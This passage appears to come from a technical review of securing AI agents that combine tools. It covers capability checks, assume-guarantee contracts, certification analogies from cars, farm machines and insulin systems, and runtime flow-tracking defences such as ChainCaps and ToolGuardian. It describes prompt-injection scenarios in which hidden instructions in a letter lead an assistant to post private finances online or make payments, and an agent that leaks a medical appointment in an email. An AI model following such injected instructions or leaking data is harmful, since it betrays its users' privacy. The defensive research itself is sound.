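A check based on capabilities avoids most of this work. The host can compute one closure for all 20 tools together, and if it contains nothing forbidden, no subset of those tools can reach anything forbidden. The time grows in proportion to n + mk, where n is the number of capabilities, m the number of rules and k the largest number of conditions in a rule. With 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules of up to three conditions, that is roughly 16,000 simple steps.

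Wang and colleagues designed such a check to run when a user installs a skill. It combines the capabilities of the installed skills, adds those of the new one and looks for patterns that the new skill completes. It blocks the installation if it finds a critical pattern, such as the dropper, and shows a warning for other patterns. A separate report lists the pairs of skills responsible. The check and the report both took less than a millisecond on the ClawHub collection.

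If the full set is unsafe, the host can find a small group of tools that causes the problem:

1. Start with all 20 tools.
2. Remove one tool and compute the closure of the rest.
3. If the rest are still unsafe, leave that tool out. If they are now safe, put it back.
4. Repeat until every tool has had its turn.

The remaining tools form a minimal unsafe set, which would become safe if any one of them were removed. The procedure needs only 20 closures after the initial check. In the household example, it would discard the tools that play no part and leave a pair such as the receipt reader and the mail tool. Other minimal unsafe sets may exist, so the host has to check again after it fixes one.

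Spera states that deciding whether a given set of tools is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would put it among problems with no known polynomial-time algorithm. This appears to be a mistake, because the host can compute the closure of the set and then the closure with each tool removed in turn. For a set of five tools, that takes six quick computations.

Listing every minimal unsafe set is the hard part, because there can be exponentially many. Suppose a leak takes 20 steps, and each step can use either of two tools that no other step uses. Those 40 tools then form 2²⁰ minimal unsafe sets, or just over a million. Spera suggests preparing such a list in advance, which might work for a small system. A host that only needs to approve or reject one set can compute that set's closure instead.

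The three-capability example contradicts another of Spera's claims, that each added capability expands the closure by less than the one before. If an agent starts with no capabilities, adding the ability to read files adds one item to the closure. Adding the ability to send data out then adds two, that ability and the leak. A new tool can therefore be more dangerous in an agent that already has many tools, so a deployer should review the twentieth tool at least as carefully as the first.

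For the ten patterns that Wang and colleagues used, checking pairs would find every unsafe set. Each of their three-capability patterns contains a two-capability one, so any set that matches a pattern includes a pair, or a single skill, that also matches one. If a policy allowed any two of three capabilities but forbade all three together, checking pairs could miss an unsafe set, because the three capabilities could come from three different tools. A host with such a policy should check the full set.

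The result depends on accurate labels and complete rules. If somebody forgets to record that the receipt reader can contact the internet, the closure will miss whatever follows from that, so labels should come from inspecting or running the tool where possible. The rules also have to cover capabilities that the host supplies itself. An agent with a command line can already read files and send them out, whatever its other tools do.

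Somebody who knows the job should decide what to do about a flagged set. The deployer might remove a tool, replace it with one that can do less, or split the work between unconnected agents. If the job requires the whole set, as the household's does, the deployer can keep it and limit how the agent uses it. Flagged sets are also the best candidates for tests with the real model, because a tester will have time for only a few of the possible sequences of calls. Twenty tools can be called in 6,840 sequences of three, even without repeating a tool.

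## Certifying a part for assemblies not yet known

A host can check a set of twenty tools once the set is known, but a publisher or registry has to vouch for a tool before anyone has chosen the others. Makers of car parts, farm machinery and medical devices face the same difficulty. They certify a part subject to stated conditions, and somebody else has to show that those conditions hold wherever the part is used.

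### Contracts with assumptions

Engineers call this kind of conditional promise an assume-guarantee contract, written C = (A, G), where A is what the part assumes about its environment and G is what it guarantees if A holds. According to *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023), a part fulfils the contract if it satisfies G in every environment that satisfies A. G need not hold in any other environment.

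Suppose the publisher of the household's receipt reader guarantees that the text of the receipts stays private, provided that no other tool sends it outside. The household also has an archive tool, which files documents on the user's own computer. Its publisher guarantees that it sends nothing outside, and assumes nothing. Three statements are enough to describe the case:

- p: the archive tool sends the text outside.
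- q: some third tool sends the text outside.
- r: the text stays private.

With ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the reader's contract is A₁ = ¬p ∧ ¬q and G₁ = r. The archive tool's is A₂ = true and G₂ = ¬p. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) gives this rule for joining two contracts:

A = (A₁ ∧ A₂) ∨ (A₁ ∧ ¬G₁) ∨ (A₂ ∧ ¬G₂)

G = (G₁ ∨ ¬A₁) ∧ (G₂ ∨ ¬A₂)

The joint guarantee is that each part keeps its promise whenever its own assumption holds. The joint assumption is looser than A₁ and A₂ together. Its last two terms cover cases in which a part breaks its promise although its assumption holds, which a correctly built part never does. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) explains the reason for this: one part's guarantee may already meet some of the other's assumption, so the pair does not need to assume it again. For the two tools,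 the rule gives:

A = (¬p ∧ ¬q) ∨ (¬p ∧ ¬q ∧ ¬r) ∨ p = p ∨ ¬q

G = (r ∨ p ∨ q) ∧ ¬p

The archive tool's guarantee rules out p, which leaves the assumption ¬q and the guarantee r ∨ q. In words, the receipts stay private unless a third tool sends them out.

The mail tool is such a third tool. Its publisher cannot promise that it never sends text outside, because it is made to send messages. Once the household installs it, the reader's certificate may no longer apply, even though the reader has not changed. A more useful certificate would assume only that no tool sends the text to an address the user has not approved. The mail tool could meet that condition if it accepted only approved addresses.

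These contracts do not cover guarantees such as non-interference, which a tester cannot judge from a single run.

### Car parts designed for an unknown car

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, lets a supplier develop a part as a "safety element out of context". *Design Assurance Evaluation of Microcontrollers for safety critical Avionics* (2018) describes this as a special development process for generic components, such as microcontrollers, designed without a particular system in mind. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the future vehicle. A chip maker might assume, for example, that a separate circuit will restart the chip if it stops responding. An accredited organisation such as TÜV SÜD can verify that the supplier followed the standard.

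The integrator, which builds the part into a larger system, must then show that the assumptions hold. If its design has no restart circuit, it has to add one, find another safety measure or have the supplier reassess the chip.

In aviation, the buyer of a part also has a lot of work to do. *Assurance Benefits of ISO 26262 compliant Microcontrollers for safety-critical Avionics* (2018) lists what certification guidance expects of a company that puts a complex bought-in chip into an aircraft. The company must show that its use of the chip is consistent with the system's requirements, and must check, on the chip itself, the requirements that come from other hardware and software. For the most complex chips, it must also understand how the chip can fail in the configuration it has chosen.

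An integrator cannot check an assumption that nobody wrote down. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence. A reviewer can use it to ask whether the supplier considered how others would integrate the part, and whether the manufacturer considered how people would use the product. The paper also notes that ISO 26262 does not sufficiently cover functions that depend on awareness of their surroundings. A separate standard, ISO/PAS 21448, deals with harm from the limits of such functions. Many agent failures are closer to this kind of harm than to a malfunction. For example, a receipt reader has not malfunctioned when it accurately transcribes a hidden instruction.

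Under ISO 26262, carmakers also validate safety goals on the system as installed in the vehicle, with a pass or fail criterion for each goal. They may sell the same system in many variants, so *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) proposes developing and validating a worst-case variant that represents the rest. A deployer could use this approach for a capability check, because in Spera's model the full set of tools is always the worst case. It would work less well for testing the AI model's behaviour, because the AI model might make a mistake with five tools that it does not make with twenty.

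In the European Union, an authority must approve a new model of car before the manufacturer can sell it, a process called type approval. Authorities also approve some components separately, such as headlamps and tyres, but the car's manufacturer is still responsible to the authority for the whole vehicle and for making each car match the approved type. Separate rules cover later software updates. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so one company is also responsible for the whole vehicle. By default, no single company has that responsibility for the household assistant, because the host maker, the deployer and the user may each have chosen some of its tools.

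### Cars that exchange messages with strangers

A carmaker at least knows which parts it is assembling. Vehicle-to-vehicle messaging is closer to the situation of an agent that discovers tools, because cars that have never met must decide within moments whether to rely on each other's messages. Brecht, Therriault and colleagues (2018), in *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications*, set out the leading US design, which works as follows:

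1. A certification service decides which types of device may take part, and another component confirms that a particular device is eligible.
2. An authority gives the device an enrolment certificate. It acts as a passport, and the device uses it only to request other certificates.
3. The device receives at least 20 message certificates for each week, and each expires at the end of its week. The car switches between them, for example every five minutes, so that outsiders cannot easily track it.
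4. The car broadcasts its position, speed and recent path up to ten times a second and signs each message. A receiving car checks the signature and decides whether to warn its driver.
5. Cars report suspicious messages to a misbehaviour authority. If the authority finds a device at fault, it puts the device on a revocation list and has its future certificate requests refused.

At full scale, the system would issue about 300 billion certificates a year to 300 million vehicles. Cars connect to it too rarely to collect certificates as they need them, so each would store one to three years' worth. A misbehaving car could therefore have years of valid certificates left, and other cars need the revocation list to recognise it. Brecht and colleagues note that frequent renewal would make the list unnecessary, since the system could refuse to renew a misbehaving car's certificates. Agents that work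 online could renew their certificates much more often than cars can.

Europe and China use the same two stages. In *Comparison of Credential Management Systems*, Chen (2026) found that the three schemes now have compatible certificate formats but still differ in how a device applies for certificates and which cryptographic methods they use by default.

A valid signature cannot show that a message is true. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) points out that a compromised car, or one with a damaged sensor, can broadcast a false position that passes every cryptographic check. A signed tool can likewise return false results. A car that receives a false position can at least compare it with its own sensor readings or with the laws of motion, but an agent often has no independent way to check what a tool returns.

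The messages themselves are in everyday use in some places. In Europe, about 2.5 million equipped vehicles and 3,000 roadside units were in service by April 2026, according to a Toyota engineer quoted by Traffic Technology Today. CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, reported in *It starts with a signal* that Volkswagen had produced 2.3 million equipped cars for Europe. So most of the cars exchanging messages there are probably the same make, although the system also works between makes.

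In the first half of 2026, 4.03% of new passenger cars in China had the technology as standard, according to 范's *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X？* (2026) in National Business Daily. An unnamed industry source told the paper that work on a mandatory standard had begun. India plans to require the technology in all new vehicles from October 2028. Haberler's *Araçtan Araca İletişimde Yeni Dönem* (2026) describes the plan's first phase, in 2027. The US government proposed a similar requirement in 2017 but later withdrew it.

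The rules for issuing certificates are less settled in North America than in Europe. Several companies issue certificates commercially in the United States, according to USDOT's *V2X Security factsheet*. But *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025), by the industry association 5GAA, found no common policy for these companies in the US or Canada, though some providers had written their own, incomplete policies. The European Union has a common policy, and the European Commission publishes lists of trusted authorities on a website it still calls a pilot.

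The least developed part is the response to a car that sends false messages. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024) describes, for example, a passenger car posing as an ambulance to change a traffic light. An authority could update the offending device, stop issuing certificates to it or revoke those it has. But the systems then being deployed had no specified rules for choosing among these responses, and 5GAA warned that inconsistent decisions could seem unfair. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026) defines the format of a misbehaviour report, but the EU's certificate policy still leaves the requirements for the reporting system to a future version.

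Brecht and colleagues designed their system for applications that warn the driver but do not control the car. Volkswagen likewise says its system displays warnings to the people inside. On this basis, a risk assessment concluded that an attack on the certificate system would not directly endanger lives, and that the main danger was drivers switching the system off after too many false warnings. An agent that acts on what it receives, without a person in between, would need stronger evidence than the cars do.

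### Certificates that machines evaluate

The cars' certificates establish that a device belongs to the system but do not state what it can safely do with another device. Schneider and Trapp proposed conditional safety certificates for that purpose in 2013. A conditional certificate is similar to an assume-guarantee contract, but machines check its assumptions when they connect. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2021), in *WAP*, describe its three elements:

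- A guarantee is a safety property that the system promises to others.
- A demand is a safety property that the system needs from another system.
- Runtime evidence is the yes-or-no result of a check in the field, such as a temperature or location check.

A safety expert or an authorised body examines the safety argument and issues the certificate during development. Each guarantee has a logical formula specifying the demands and evidence it needs. The systems evaluate these formulas in the field without an expert present.

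The main example is a round baler, a machine that gathers cut grass or straw into bales. The baler can control the speed and steering of the tractor that pulls it, while a scanner on the tractor locates the rows to collect. The three devices may come from different manufacturers. One hazard is that the tractor starts moving by itself while somebody is near it. Schneider and colleagues rate the protection this requires on an agricultural safety scale. Level d is needed near houses, where bystanders are more common, but the less strict level c is enough elsewhere.

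The baler offers three guarantees, from full automation anywhere to a restricted mode without automatic steering. Suppose their formulas are:

- Full automation anywhere: g₁ = D ∧ S
- Full automation away from houses: g₂ = C ∧ S ∧ R
- Restricted mode: g₃ = true

D means that the tractor guarantees level d, C that it guarantees at least level c, S that the scanner meets its safety requirements, and R that a reliable position check places the machines away from houses. If a farmer connects a tractor certified to level c in a remote field, the evaluation runs from the supporting devices up to the baler:

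1. The tractor reports level c, so C is true and D is false.
2. The scanner reports that it meets its requirements, so S is true.
3. The position check finds no houses nearby, so R is true.
4. The baler calculates g₁ = false ∧ true = false, and g₂ = true ∧ true ∧ true = true.
5. The baler offers full automation in this field, because g₂ is the best guarantee that holds.

If the farmer moves the machines to a field beside a playground, R becomes false. Only g₃ still holds, so the baler offers the restricted mode. Nobody has to test this combination of tractor, baler and scanner beforehand, because each manufacturer considers only the systems its own product depends on directly.

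The method requires manufacturers to agree on a lot in advance. They need a shared standard that defines each service and safety property, because otherwise the tractor's guarantee could not be matched to the baler's demand. In the example, they have also agreed that the maker of the baling application is responsible for the whole assembly while it runs. The position check must itself be safe, because a wrong result could turn on full automation next to the playground.

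Schneider and colleagues call their certificates an early implementation that still lacks maturity. Comparable farm products on the market at the time worked only in fixed pairs that the manufacturers had analysed in advance. The researchers left the effect of security flaws on safety, and uncertainty about the surroundings, to future work, though both would matter a great deal for agents.

### Glucose monitors, insulin pumps and dosing software

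The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves medical parts for use with other parts. An automated insulin system has a monitor that measures glucose, software that calculates the dose and a pump that delivers it. The FDA created a separate class for each, starting with Dexcom's G6 monitor in March 2018. A pump from Tandem Diabetes Care followed in February 2019. Muoio's *Interoperable automated glycemic controller receives De Novo clearance* reports that the FDA authorised Tandem's dosing software that December. A company with a substantially equivalent product can use a shorter review than earlier monitors needed.

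Each class comes with special controls, which are requirements specific to that type of device. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets numeric limits for a monitor's accuracy in adults. These are the main ones:

| Monitor's reading | How close it must be to a laboratory measurement | Share of readings that must be this close |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | Within 15 mg/dL | More than 85% |
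| 70–180 mg/dL | Within 15% | More than 70% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | Within 15% | More than 80% |
| Whole range | Within 20% | More than 87% |

The study has to support each share with 95% confidence. Very large errors have separate limits. For example, when the monitor shows less than 70, no laboratory value in the study may be above 180, because software relying on that reading could withhold insulin from a patient who needs it. The monitor also may not have data gaps long enough to prevent connected devices from working as intended. The maker of the dosing software can therefore rely on known limits without testing every monitor from the beginning.

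FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) puts most of the work of combination on the maker of that software. By default, the software may take readings only from monitors in the FDA's class and send commands only to pumps in the corresponding class. The maker must also:

- specify how well connected devices have to perform, and ensure that they do
- authenticate each device and exchange information such as battery level and pump errors
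- keep treatment safe when a connection fails or a value falls outside the specified range
- record commands, confirmations, alarms and lost connections
- agree with the other manufacturers who will report injuries, handle complaints and investigate faults
- name the compatible devices and configurations on the label

A patient therefore cannot connect any three devices just because each belongs to the right class. The software's maker still has to list the combinations it supports and provide clinical data on how the software performs.

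Companies continue to use this route. The FDA cleared the software for Insulet's Omnipod 5 (*510(k) Clearance Letter*, 2025) and software from Medtronic (*510(k) Clearance Letter*, 2026). Each company also makes a pump for its software, so these clearances are weaker evidence that software and pumps from unrelated companies work well together.

Some risks remain after approval. The FDA warned that lost communication or a security flaw could still cause the wrong dose, according to Health Data Management's *FDA clears interoperable automated glycemic controller*. In 2024, Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app that could crash and restart repeatedly, draining the connected pump's battery. The pump could then shut down and stop delivering insulin. This problem arose even though Tandem made both the app and the pump, and a test that checked only the app's display would have missed it.

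### What carries over to agents

A publisher could attach conditions to a tool in much the same way. The manifest for the receipt reader might guarantee that the tool opens only the files it is given and never uses the network. It might also list an assumption that the host keeps the resulting text away from unapproved addresses. The host could check that assumption against the mail tool's guarantees, as the baler checks its demands against the tractor's, and refuse or restrict the combination if they did not match. The FDA's rules suggest also requiring that a tool handling sensitive data connect only to approved types of tool, and that publishers agree beforehand who will investigate an incident.

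The differences are larger than the shared vocabulary of parts and interfaces suggests.

| | Vehicles, farm machines and insulin systems | An agent's tools |
|---|---|---|
| What passes between parts | Measurements and commands in an agreed format | Often open text |
| Hazards | Engineers list them for a known use | They change with the task and the other tools |
| Response to an input | Fixed rules, or a warning to a person | A model decides |
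| Responsibility for the whole | Usually one named company | Often nobody in particular |

An insulin controller can recognise a glucose value outside the permitted range, but a host has no similar range for text, and an instruction hidden in a letter can be ordinary English. The baler's designers could also name the main hazards of baling, such as unwanted steering or acceleration, but someone who certifies a general text summariser doesn't know whether an agent will use it on recipes or tax records.

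No model developer can currently guarantee that a model will ignore instructions in a tool's output, so a publisher can't close the gap by assuming that it will. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, some attacks succeeded even against the most resistant model. A statistical guarantee like the one for glucose monitors would be possible in principle, but it would be weaker than it looked because, unlike with glucose monitors, attackers can keep rewording an instruction until the model follows it. A certificate should therefore depend on conditions that the host can enforce whatever the model does, such as a limit on where mail can go.

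Defenders of the engineering approach can reply that tools do not have to exchange open text. The receipt reader could return a date, an amount and a category from a fixed list, and the host could reject anything else. An instruction to forward a folder does not fit into a date field. MCP already lets a publisher declare a structure for a tool's parameters and results. A payment tool could accept only an amount below a set limit and a payee from an approved list. A tester could list the hazards of parts this narrow, so a conditional certificate for them would be realistic.

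The reply is good for routine jobs, but it has limits. A structure helps only if its fields are narrow, since a "notes" field can hold an injection as easily as a whole page can. A correctly formatted value may also be false. A car can broadcast the wrong position, and a forged receipt could still give the wrong amount. Some tools also exist to handle open text. The household's summariser has to read whatever the letters contain, and if it returned only dates and amounts, it would leave out most of what the family wanted to know.

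A deployer could use certified narrow tools for payments, file access and outgoing mail, and treat everything the summariser returns as untrusted. The summariser's text would still reach the model, but the model could act on it only through tools with fixed limits. The household's mail tool, for example, would check each recipient against the approved list, even when there was good reason to write to someone new.

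## Enforcing limits while the agent runs

A host often cannot rule out a dangerous set of tools in advance, because the job may need all of them or the agent may find one halfway through. The host can still limit what the agent does with them, because every call to an outside tool passes through the host, which can refuse it regardless of the model's output.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

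The simplest limit is to keep an agent from having three things in the same session: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". When an agent has all three, a single prompt injection can be enough to steal data. In a March 2026 blog post, the Model Context Protocol project describes this risk as a property of the session, because users routinely combine tools from several servers.

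A host can apply the rule by tracking what each session contains. When the household assistant opens a bank statement, the host records that the session contains private data. When the assistant opens a letter from a stranger, the host records that the session also contains untrusted content. From then on, the host refuses any call that sends data out, or asks the user first.

*MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes a variation by Tim Kellogg in which a tool is red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it takes a critical action. The agent avoids mixing the two colours. This rule also covers harm that involves no private data, such as a letter that tricks the assistant into making a payment. Kellogg labelled about 200 tools with the help of a language model.

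Both rules are easy to check, but they are too coarse for many jobs. The household's job needs all three ingredients. The rule also treats everything in the session alike, so once the assistant has read the bank statement and the letter, it can't send anyone even a blank tax form.

### Following data from tool to tool

Flow tracking sets limits on individual pieces of data, called values, such as the text of a file or the output of a tool. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that sits between the agent and its tool servers and gives every value a list of permitted destinations. When a tool combines or transforms values, the result keeps only the destinations permitted for every input value.

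Suppose the household's summariser runs on the family's own computer, and an instruction hidden in a letter tells the assistant to post the family's finances on a website. ChainCaps would handle the request as follows:

1. The assistant opens the bank statement. The household allows it to go to the screen or the family mailbox, so B(statement) = {screen, family mailbox}.
2. The assistant passes the statement to the summariser. The summariser's manifest, a machine-readable statement of what a tool does and may do, lets its results go to the screen, the family mailbox or the web.
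3. ChainCaps keeps the destinations common to both lists: B(summary) = {screen, family mailbox, web} ∩ {screen, family mailbox} = {screen, family mailbox}.
4. The assistant tries to post the summary on the website. The web is not on the summary's list, so ChainCaps refuses the call.

The general rule for a tool t that turns the values x₁ to xₖ into a result y is:

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

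Pass(t) is the list in the tool's manifest. An intersection can't add a destination, so ChainCaps allows a send only if every source that contributed to the data allowed that destination from the start. This holds even if nobody notices the hidden instruction.

The rule would also stop the assistant from mailing the summary to the accountant, who is not on the bank statement's list. The household could add the accountant's address beforehand or grant an exception. In ChainCaps, an exception is a signed token that works once, for one request and the data behind it, so the assistant could not reuse it for another address.

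A list of destinations can express more than a scale from public to secret. Representing every combination of 20 destinations would take over a million separate labels (2²⁰), but a list needs only 20 yes-or-no entries. Destinations can also be narrow, such as one folder or one section of a website.

The model is the hardest part because it reads many values together, and the host cannot tell which of them influenced what it writes next. ChainCaps therefore keeps one list for the model's whole context and narrows it whenever a new value enters. Anything the model then writes inherits that list, even when it is unrelated to the bank statement.

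Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones, using five models and running each task three times. Without ChainCaps, attacks succeeded in 25–68% of runs, depending on the model. With it, they succeeded in 0–4.8%, and the agents still completed 96–100% of the harmless tasks. ChainCaps added a median delay of 0.13 milliseconds per call. The researchers designed the tasks to focus on dangerous combinations, so the results do not show how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

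*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains that CaMeL, a forerunner from 2025, separates the agent's plan from the data it processes. If the household asks the assistant to send a summary to the accountant, a letter could influence the summary but could not add a recipient. The drawback is that some jobs need the plan to change, as when the assistant learns only by reading a letter that it needs tax advice.

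### Setting rules for the whole session

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system at Microsoft that can refuse a set of tools before the agent starts. The system, called the Dynamic Security Control Compositor, gives each tool a policy that covers the sensitivity of its data, whether it sends data out and which parts of a network it may use. It then combines the strictest parts of all the policies, so if one tool's policy forbids sending data outside the organisation, the ban covers the whole session.

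The Compositor has two modes. In clearance mode, every tool must have approval for the most sensitive data that any tool in the set handles. Taint mode drops this requirement but still refuses to combine confidential data with a tool that sends data out. The researchers wrote 16 policies for 32 tools and checked every combination of two or three policies:

| Combination | Refused in clearance mode | Refused in taint mode |
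|---|---|---|
| Two policies | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| Three policies | 95.5% | 60.5% |

These figures depend on the catalogue of tools, and they do not show how many refused combinations were dangerous. Some refusals would get in the way of ordinary work. The email policy was incompatible with every other policy in both modes, so the household assistant could not have combined its mail tool with anything else.

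While the agent runs, the Compositor also records the most sensitive data opened so far and ends the session if a forbidden send follows. The researchers demonstrated this in three scenarios but did not run live attacks or measure delay. Under their rules, the check at the start would apparently have refused the tools in all three scenarios, including the harmless one, because each set combines a tool rated for confidential data with one that sends data out. The two stages may need different sensitivity ratings before they can work together.

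*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) considers the user's task when deciding whether to allow a tool call. It first derives facts about each tool, such as "reads a database" or "contacts the network", from the tool's description, its behaviour in tests and, if available, its source code. It applies written rules to these facts. A second set of rules decides whether a call suits the current task and the calls before it. For example, ToolGuardian can approve a database tool and a project-management tool separately but stop the agent from copying database records into an online project.

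The researchers tested ToolGuardian on eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones. Using descriptions and test runs, it rejected six of the malicious tools and none of the harmless ones, but it restricted all eight harmless tools. When it also had the source code, it rejected a seventh malicious tool, but also two harmless ones. The additional evidence made it more cautious about powerful tools, even when there was a good reason for their powers.

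ToolGuardian also judged all 20 runtime scenarios correctly; the scores imply that 14 were unsafe and 6 were safe. Ravindran and Deochake wrote the scenarios alongside the rules, so a perfect score mainly shows that the software follows the rules as intended. A simpler version written in ordinary code also got all 20 right, but it missed four unsafe scenarios when the researchers removed its rules about combinations. A language model did equally well with full instructions, but without the explicit rules it blocked four of the six safe scenarios and allowed one unsafe one.

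### Starting from the harm

Someone still has to decide which flows to forbid. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method also used in aviation. The developer lists the people the agent affects, what each could lose, and which behaviour could cause that loss. The developer then turns each serious loss into a rule that software can enforce.

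Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the treatment in its email to colleagues. No attacker is involved, so a defence that looks only for prompt injection would miss the problem. Doshi and colleagues sort their rules into four groups:

- Forbidden flows: private appointment details must not go into an email to other people.
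- Required flows: after moving a meeting, the agent must notify each participant.
- Permitted flows: the first notification to each participant needs no approval.
- Flows that need confirmation: the user must approve any email that includes private details.

Required flows are a useful addition because an agent can also do harm by failing to pass on information. If the household assistant recorded a tax payment as due but never told anyone, a system that only restricted sending would not detect the failure.

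Doshi and colleagues checked their design with Alloy, a program that searches a simplified model of a system for sequences that break a rule. Alloy quickly found leaks in the unrestricted model, and none once the rules were in place. The rules still allowed safe sequences, such as moving a meeting and notifying the participants. The search covered only sequences up to a fixed length, and the researchers had not yet built the enforcement software.

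The evidence for these four designs comes from such different tests that their results do not show which is best:

| Design | Test | Attacks stopped | Useful work lost | Delay | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChainCaps | 82 live tasks with five models | Success fell from 25–68% to 0–4.8% | Up to 4% of harmless tasks | 0.13 ms median per call | Manifests are accurate and data passes through the host |
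| Compositor | Combinations of 16 policies, and three scenarios | No live attack test | 42.5–79.2% of policy pairs refused, whether harmful or not | Not reported | Policies and data ratings are accurate |
| ToolGuardian | 16 tools and 20 scenarios | 6–7 of 8 malicious tools rejected, and all 14 unsafe scenarios blocked | Up to 2 of 8 harmless tools rejected and the rest restricted | "Negligible", without a figure | Tests reveal what a tool does and the rules are complete |
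| Hazard analysis | Formal model of a calendar agent | No leaks found in the model | Not measured | Not measured | Labels are correct and developers foresee the harm |

### Who writes the manifest

All four designs depend on somebody's description of each tool. Jiang and colleagues tested how much the quality of this description matters:

| Manifest | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
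| Written by an expert | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Written naively | 27.3% | 50% |

The percentages could come from a test with as few as 11 attacks, so the exact figures may not be reliable. The difference is still large, and a poor manifest was worse on both measures.

Some false statements do more damage than others. If the summariser's publisher lists extra destinations, the bank statement's own list still keeps the summary off the web. But if the publisher conceals that the summariser contacts the internet, the data can leave without the host detecting the transfer. A host should therefore concentrate on verifying what a tool can reach.

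The publisher's description is weak evidence of a tool's safety. The malicious tools in Ravindran and Deochake's test had the same descriptions as the genuine tools they imitated. Given only the descriptions, ToolGuardian rejected five of the eight malicious tools and five of the eight harmless ones.

MCP has its own labels for tools, called annotations, which the publisher writes. Apart from a display name, there are four:

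| Annotation | What it states | If the publisher leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | Assume it can make changes |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may delete or overwrite something | Assume they may |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | Assume it may have one |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside people or systems | Assume it does |

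A host could use these annotations to decide when to show a warning. But the current specification, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires clients (the part of a host that connects to servers) to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. According to the project's blog post, most clients trust a server once someone has installed it. Whoever installs a server therefore often vouches for its annotations too, probably without realising it.

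Even accurate annotations are not enough to apply the three-ingredient rule. None of them shows whether a tool reads private data, and a web search and a mail tool could both be correctly annotated as dealing with the outside world. Labels on a tool's results cover only the intended audience, the priority and the time of the last change, so a bank statement would not be marked as sensitive.

### Proposals for sensitivity labels

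Several proposals would fill this gap. The most relevant, SEP-1913, comes from employees of GitHub and OpenAI. According to a summary in the discussion of Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862* (2025), it would let a server mark each result as sensitive, private or from an outside source, with rules to keep the marks attached as the data moves. A host could then distinguish a private search result from public ones returned by the same tool.

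SEP-1913 was still a draft in April 2026, when Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* set up a group to study it and related proposals. The group can recommend changes but not adopt them, and the July specification did not include SEP-1913's new labels. The project's August roadmap also doesn't list annotations among its five priority areas, and maintainers review proposals in those areas first. Publishers can already add their own labels in a general-purpose field, but an ordinary host won't be able to interpret them.

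Standard labels would make flow tracking easier to adopt, but a dishonest publisher could still falsify them. The deployer is the natural choice to decide where its own data may go. A registry or an independent inspector can supply the facts about a tool by running it. The Compositor's designers suggest letting developers write the policies for their tools but having a central security team set minimum levels, because developers have a reason to choose the most permissive policy.

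For a local tool, the host can also enforce part of the manifest. If the manifest lists no need for network access, as with the summariser, the host can run the tool in a sandbox that blocks it, even if the publisher lied. For a tool with no manifest, the host should assume that its output is untrusted and that it can send data out. ChainCaps uses names and descriptions to predict which unknown tools can cause outside effects. It found all of them in the researchers' collection but raised many false alarms, so it is better suited to drafting a manifest than finalising it.

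### Data the host cannot follow

Flow tracking works only where the host can monitor how data moves. Most attacks that still succeeded against ChainCaps used command-line programs or scripts that the agent wrote and ran later, or relied on instructions hidden in outside content. A command can pass data from one program to another without a separate tool call for the host to check. Stopping such transfers requires controls in the operating system or the network.

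A tool may read and send data in a single call. If the host checks only the data that the agent already holds, it will detect a private file only after the file has been sent. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) therefore works out which restrictions a call would create before allowing it, then checks the actual result. The first check still relies on an accurate description of the tool.

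A search for copied text can also miss a fact that the model has reworded. "The family is three months behind on its mortgage" might share no phrase with the bank statement that revealed it. ChainCaps handles this by restricting everything the model writes after reading the statement. *SPA* (2026) similarly gives a model's output all the restrictions of its inputs, so an attacker cannot remove them by asking for a summary.

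*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) adds a check of the outgoing text. The checker receives every private record that might have influenced the text and looks for paraphrases, telling omissions and coded references. This could allow more harmless messages through, but the checker can misjudge them. None of these methods fully covers facts that the agent reveals through its choices. If it contacts a debt adviser straight after reading the statement, even a blank message may reveal something.

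### Labels that spread

Cautious tracking creates the opposite problem, which researchers call label creep. Suppose the assistant also reads a medical letter that may appear only on the screen. The assistant can then no longer mail the bank summary even to the family, because its whole context is now restricted to the screen. The list of permitted destinations can only shrink as the session continues, and eventually the assistant may be unable to send anything.

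Starting a fresh session for each task reduces wrongful refusals. In ChainCaps, it cut them from 45% to 20% on a set of difficult harmless tasks, though 20% is still a lot for everyday use. Splitting the work between agents can help too. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated tasks of 20 tool calls and measured the share of calls that ended up with a sensitive label.

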